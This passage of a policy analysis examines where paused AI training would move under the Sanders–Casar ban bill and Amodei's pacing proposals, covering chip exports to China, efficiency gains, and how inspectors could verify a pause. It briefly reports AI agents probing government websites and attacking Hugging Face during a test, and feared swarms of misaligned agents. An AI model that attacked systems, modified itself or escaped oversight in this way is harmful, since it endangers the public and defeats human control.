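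Both orders worked within a day because a single company ran each system on computers it controlled. A government could stop a known company's training runs just as quickly if it had the legal power. Bills to pause training would have to supply that power. Italians could get around their country's order in a few minutes with a VPN because ChatGPT was still running abroad, but a developer evading a training halt would need a data centre full of advanced chips and the staff to run it. The Italian figures therefore probably exaggerate how fast training would move, but they are little help in predicting where it would be after several years, when a developer would have had time to build elsewhere.

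The companies also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic each faced a specific complaint that they could fix within weeks, and they got their customers back afterward. If a government stopped training because the next generation of models might be too dangerous, no company could end the halt by adding a new classifier. The longer the halt lasted, the more a company would gain by moving.

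A long ban on use might also slow development by cutting the revenue that pays for it, much as limits on building nuclear plants slowed improvements in their design. The nineteen-day halt of one product was too short to show this effect, especially since Anthropic could still sell its other models.

The June directive came closest to halting development by barring Anthropic's own foreign staff from the company's best models. If such orders become common, foreign researchers at American laboratories will have a reason to work elsewhere. To see whether that has begun, analysts could use employment records to compare departures of foreign and American staff, before and after June 2026, at Anthropic and at laboratories that received no order.

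## Where would paused AI development go?

No government has ordered companies to stop training advanced AI models, so there is no record of where that work would go. But by December 2026, several proposals were specific enough to show which ways of continuing the work they would block and which they would leave open.

### What the proposals would stop

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the strictest of these proposals, would temporarily pause work on advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

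According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the pause in the House bill generally covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. By most outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the lower threshold would cover far more than each year's newest models.

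During the pause, nobody could train or modify a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. The bill would also forbid fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Most chatbots already in use could apparently keep running.

The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, whatever their quality. Companies would then need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding also ended when new rules replaced it. A president who disliked the law could rush out weak rules, and one who wanted a permanent pause could leave posts in the department empty.

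The permanent ban became narrower before the bill reached Congress. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The later definition, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers AI that exceeds people in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans some warning signs, such as an AI's ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify its own functions.

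Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could forfeit assets. The sponsors' summary also includes a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but that this did not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely.

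His main concern is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. He suggested a law that would bar companies from using a much more capable new model this way for the first 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety work. The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that six more generations of models would bring AI that nobody could stop, in which case six 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days.

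On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay development by 12 to 18 months in total. But Häggström's figure is an upper limit, as he says, because he assumes no progress during the wait. In practice, developers could keep using the previous model. If the new model made research 50% faster, 60 days with the old one would achieve as much as 40 days with the new one, so the wait would delay them by only 20 days. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the delay would be 54 days. The rule would therefore slow companies down more as AI took over more of the research, which is the situation Amodei fears.

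According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his outline also includes risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators embedded in companies, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before making its models more capable. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough.

Neither American proposal would bind China. A treaty could, if it included something like the compute limit and chip tracking in *The Closing Window*. In June 2026, Anthropic also suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on missile treaties. Scientific American found the proposal short on specifics and quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that it was a genuine call to slow down.

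President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

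*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described Sanders and Casar's bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, with majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress begins in January, and Trump could veto it. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic Party would need many Republican votes.

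### Would the work move to China?

Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The strength of their objection depends on how far behind China is. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger, especially when judged by whether China could go on to push the frontier much further itself. Trump says the United States leads "by a lot".

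These are opinions, and Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject. Test scores would not settle the question either, because a Chinese developer can narrow the gap through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A company that catches up this way may do much worse when it has no stronger model to copy.

If Amodei is right about the American lead, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. Waiting periods of 60 to 90 days per model generation would use up the whole lead within two to six generations if Chinese developers kept their pace. But if those developers learn much of what they know from American models, an American pause might slow both countries.

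Only extra Chinese work that the pause caused would count as leakage, for example because Chinese companies gained American customers, staff or chips.

Chips are the most important of these. American AI companies buy huge numbers of them, and if a pause stopped those companies from training new models, chip makers would have a strong reason to sell elsewhere. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

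By a rough calculation, the 880,000 approved chips could have completed a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about eight hours, if all of them could work on a single run. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for an H200. At that rate, the run would take about 290,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. One export decision could therefore undo much of what a domestic pause achieved.

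Export rules also have to deal with chips that never enter China. Until recently, Chinese developers could legally rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such rentals on 16 November. A week later it put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, on a trade blacklist with six other companies from Southeast Asia. Megaspeed had been accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Commerce agents investigated the company for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, about a year before the blacklisting.

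Congress may tighten the controls further. One version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which members of both parties wanted to attach to the annual defence bill, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Amodei supports this bill and two others on chips. Sanders and Casar also mention export controls as a policy for the United States to pursue, but don't require them to be in place before the pause begins. Their plan would displace the most work if American companies had to stop at once while their suppliers kept selling to everyone else.

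A rival can skip training by stealing a finished model. The trained parameters, or weights, fit in files that a thief can copy, so the difficulty of theft doesn't depend on how many operations went into training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants stronger protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. A delay could therefore reduce displacement if the company used the time to secure its models.

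US control over AI chips most resembles its control over nuclear fuel in the 1970s, which lasted only until customers could easily buy elsewhere. China also makes AI chips, and US control would weaken if those became good and plentiful enough. The comparison fails in two ways. A reprocessing plant is hard to hide and takes years to build, whereas smugglers can ship servers in a crate and customers can rent them remotely. Reprocessing also lost money, so most countries had little reason to fight for it.

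An agreement with China would do more than any of these controls, but the two governments have barely started working on one. During President Xi's visit in September, they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might help contain an accident, but it would not limit AI training. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement on inspections and safety standards.

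China's reaction to the idea of pacing was hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants to limit China's chips while also seeking its cooperation. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could both give up tests in the air and still develop bombs underground, but a freeze on AI at today's level would keep China behind. Its leaders would therefore probably ask for something in return, most obviously chips.

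### Would it move to other developers?

Several American companies held back some of their work in autumn 2026, which gives a first look at how rivals behave when a leader slows down. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

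Google continued its releases, bringing out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. These releases aren't evidence of leakage, although critics contrasted them with Anthropic's restraint. Google must have trained at least some of the models before its rivals paused. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* found that Anthropic first disclosed its delay in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, after Google's releases had begun.

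Anthropic also kept releasing models, launching Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. By the end of November it had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, but customers could still buy everything it had already released. Most therefore had no reason to go elsewhere, and a six-week delay was too short to tell whether researchers or investors would leave.

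Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Mythos from February to June 2026 is slightly more informative. Amodei later wrote that it had probably cost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a company that pauses loses some of its lead even if its rivals continue at the same pace, so this does not show that any work moved to them. Showing that would require evidence that Google or OpenAI started larger training runs, hired more people or bought more chips because of the delay.

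The closest earlier case is the 1974 pause in gene-splicing research, when scientists agreed among themselves to wait. That pause covered a whole group of researchers, whereas each AI company decided its own dates and its competitors could sell products in the meantime. Amodei considers a six-week wait "very substantial" because the leading American companies are only a few months apart. That narrow gap is also a reason not to expect any of them to wait much longer alone.

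The Sanders–Casar bill would apply to every company above the threshold, whoever paid for the work, so privately funded work would not escape it as it escaped the rules on stem cells and dangerous viruses. Work could still move to American companies that stayed below the threshold, and some of them might welcome the bill for that reason. But some critics expect AI regulation to hurt small companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, said that under Amodei's plan, big laboratories with armies of lawyers would end up writing the rules and shutting out newcomers.

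Open-weight models are harder to control. The bill would forbid anyone to fine-tune a covered model during the pause, but a person with a downloaded copy and their own hardware could do it without a company's permission. Someone outside the United States could do it legally. These users could adapt a model for a new purpose or remove its safeguards, but they could not make it much more capable without large amounts of computing power. The pause would therefore do almost nothing to prevent misuse of existing open-weight models, but it would still limit the next generation. If Chinese companies kept publishing stronger models, American customers would have a free alternative to the paused American ones.

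### Would developers find cheaper methods?

A limit on training compute becomes weaker as methods improve. Suppose efficiency triples every year, so that a result that now takes N operations will take N/3ᵗ after t years. The table shows what this would mean for two models, one at the bill's threshold today and one at ten times that threshold.

| Years from now | Operations for a result that takes 10²⁵ today | Operations for a result that takes 10²⁶ today |
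|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

The smaller model would fall below a fixed threshold almost immediately, and the larger one after about 2.1 years. The new department could respond by cutting the threshold by two-thirds each year, and its power to adjust the threshold annually appears to allow this. But each cut would apply the rules to more companies and universities, and the department would have to notice improvements that developers had good reason to keep quiet about.

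The yearly tripling of efficiency is an assumption, and a pause might slow it by forbidding the large training runs that researchers need to find out whether some ideas work at scale. But researchers can test many other ideas on small models. China would not be bound by the pause, and any method its researchers published would be available to everyone. For these reasons, *The Closing Window* proposes restricting efficiency research too, which would mean policing mathematics and computer code rather than data centres.

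A company could also stay under the limit through distillation, which here means training a small model on the answers of a large one that is already on the market. If the threshold counts only the operations used to train the small model, most of the computation behind it goes uncounted. Developers can also get more out of an existing model by giving it better tools or more time on a problem, neither of which involves training.

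The bill's list of forbidden abilities would close part of this gap, because it would apply to what a system can do rather than how much computing went into it. But nobody can test a model for these abilities until it exists. Officials would also have to decide what counts as having each ability. Today's chatbots, for example, probably have the ability to deceive people if sometimes telling a convincing lie is enough.

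Switching to a more efficient training method that a pause does not cover is much like Genentech's use of a synthetic insulin gene, which the federal guidelines did not cover. But the synthetic gene was also safer in one respect, and the training method has no such advantage. It produces an equally capable model for less money, so more people can afford to make one, and some of them will be less careful.

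### Would progress jump afterwards?

A pause would delay some of the work and might lead companies to do some of it sooner. A bill takes months to pass, so AI companies would have time to rush their work, as countries testing nuclear weapons did before the 1958 moratorium. They could start their largest training runs early and release the resulting models before the law took effect, perhaps with less testing than usual.

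The size of the jump after the pause would depend on what people had been allowed to accumulate. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies would probably keep buying chips to serve customers of their existing models. They could switch many of those chips to training the day the pause ended. If, in round figures, the stock of chips doubled and efficiency tripled every year, companies could train with the equivalent of 36 times as much computing power after two years (4 × 9). If the pause also stopped improvements in efficiency, the increase would be fourfold.

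The other Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt construction of new data centres but let companies keep training in the ones they already had. Because chips need power and cooling to be useful, this would limit the stockpile of chips better than a ban on training would, although companies could still store chips in warehouses or send them to data centres abroad.

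A government could spread out the jump by raising the threshold in steps. If each step allowed a threefold increase, and developers could study each new generation before the next step, a 36-fold increase would take four steps. Amodei's safety thresholds would work similarly, except that a company would move up when it met a safety standard rather than on a set date. A standard is the better exit condition if somebody can measure safety well enough to apply it, but nobody has yet shown that they can.

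Companies could also assemble data and write code for their next models during an AI pause, much as the Soviet Union prepared for new tests during the moratorium. But a bomb test is over in seconds, while a company can copy a new model and sell it to millions of customers. A sudden jump in AI capability would therefore leave less time to discover a problem before many people depended on the system.

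### How could anyone check?

With voluntary delays, outsiders mostly have to take a company's word. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date for its training run or would see the rescheduled run begin. The blogger still believed that the schedule had changed in some way, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. But a government that stopped its own companies would want stronger evidence about a rival country's companies.

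Inspectors could begin by counting chips. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so each one could go into a register when it leaves the factory. Inspectors would then compare the register with the chips in declared data centres and look for any that were missing. Nvidia has taken a small step towards this by announcing that some cloud companies abroad must verify where its chips are.

The count would have to be very accurate. If a country had a million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, 10,000 would still be missing. On the assumptions used above, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. If efficiency then tripled each year for two years, 1,000 chips, or 0.1% of the country's total, could do the same job in 32 days.

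Inspectors could also check power use. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, 10,000 chips need 14 megawatts. Inspectors could look for this in electricity records, or for the heat in satellite images. The largest data centres use many times as much power and would be very hard to hide. But an ordinary data centre or factory might also use 14 megawatts, and 1,000 chips would need only about 1.4 megawatts.

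Neither method shows what the chips are doing. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the same data centre could legally be used to answer customers' questions but not to train a new model. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so inspectors could examine the network equipment and ask for records of each large job. They could also check the records by repeating parts of randomly chosen jobs. These checks require access to the building and to commercial secrets.

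Amodei's waiting period would be even harder to verify, because the company could keep training. The only thing to check would be whether its researchers had used a particular model to help them, which satellites could not detect. Amodei would rely on embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with the same access as employees. He compares them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let such evaluators in, but TheZvi says they have not received the full access promised because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. This problem would be much worse if the evaluators came from a rival country.

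A large training run resembles a nuclear test in the air because it needs special equipment and leaves signs that outsiders can look for. A small run is more like a Soviet germ laboratory, whose equipment also had an innocent use. As methods improve, dangerous work gradually moves from large runs to small ones. Muffling the explosion was the only comparable help nuclear testers had, and the instruments for detecting tests kept improving.

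People could reveal what instruments missed, as defectors did with the Soviet biological programme. Some employees of AI companies already speak out, including some who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Staff in a secret Chinese project would take a much greater risk by doing so.

### Does it matter where a dangerous AI is built?

With most technologies, a country that stops dangerous work protects its own people from accidents. If a chemical plant moves abroad and explodes, the country that closed it is safe. Loss of control over an AI system is different because the system could do harm through the internet wherever its developers were. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, a swarm that started in another country would be nearly as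 dangerous to Americans as one that started in the United States.

So in the break-even test, even a government that cared only about its own citizens could not treat the relative hazard, h, as close to zero for work that had moved abroad. If the new developers were equally careful and capable, h would be about 1, and it would be higher if they were less careful. It could be lower at first, because a developer with fewer chips would build weaker systems, which could do less damage even if they escaped.

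The lost protection, B, depends partly on whether safety researchers can continue their work. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 but that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, researchers could learn a lot during a pause without new models, which weakens Belrose's objection that safety work would stall. However, a ban on fine-tuning would stop many of their experiments unless the new department exempted them. Defenders would also have to look for software flaws without newer models.

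The following figures are invented. They set B at 0.2 and compare a low leakage share with a high one.

| Leakage share (S) | Relative hazard (h) | S × h + B | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | Falls by 70% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | Falls by half |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | Falls by 30% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.7 | Rises by 70% |

With h at 3, the pause stops being worthwhile once more than about 27% of the work moves. An American pause with tight chip controls might stay below that threshold for a year or two, because a foreign developer would need time to find chips and staff. Without chip controls, or after several years of improvements in methods, the pause would be much harder to justify. These figures exclude any lasting benefit from safety rules written during the pause, and they are unreliable if most of the danger comes from whoever first builds an extremely powerful system.

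On this point AI most resembles gain-of-function research, since a virus that escaped from any laboratory could also reach every country. Virologists arguing about the risk can look at past laboratory infections, but AI has very few comparable events. One is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an AI company, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. By Amodei's account, it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He treats it as a warning of something much larger, while others could take it as a sign that companies can contain such failures.

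If a danger threatens everyone, a rival also has its own reason to stop, as in Grace's simple game. Chinese leaders could act on that reason without trusting Washington, but they would have to believe the danger is real. They are unlikely to believe a warning from an American government whose president says that whoever wins superintelligence wins.
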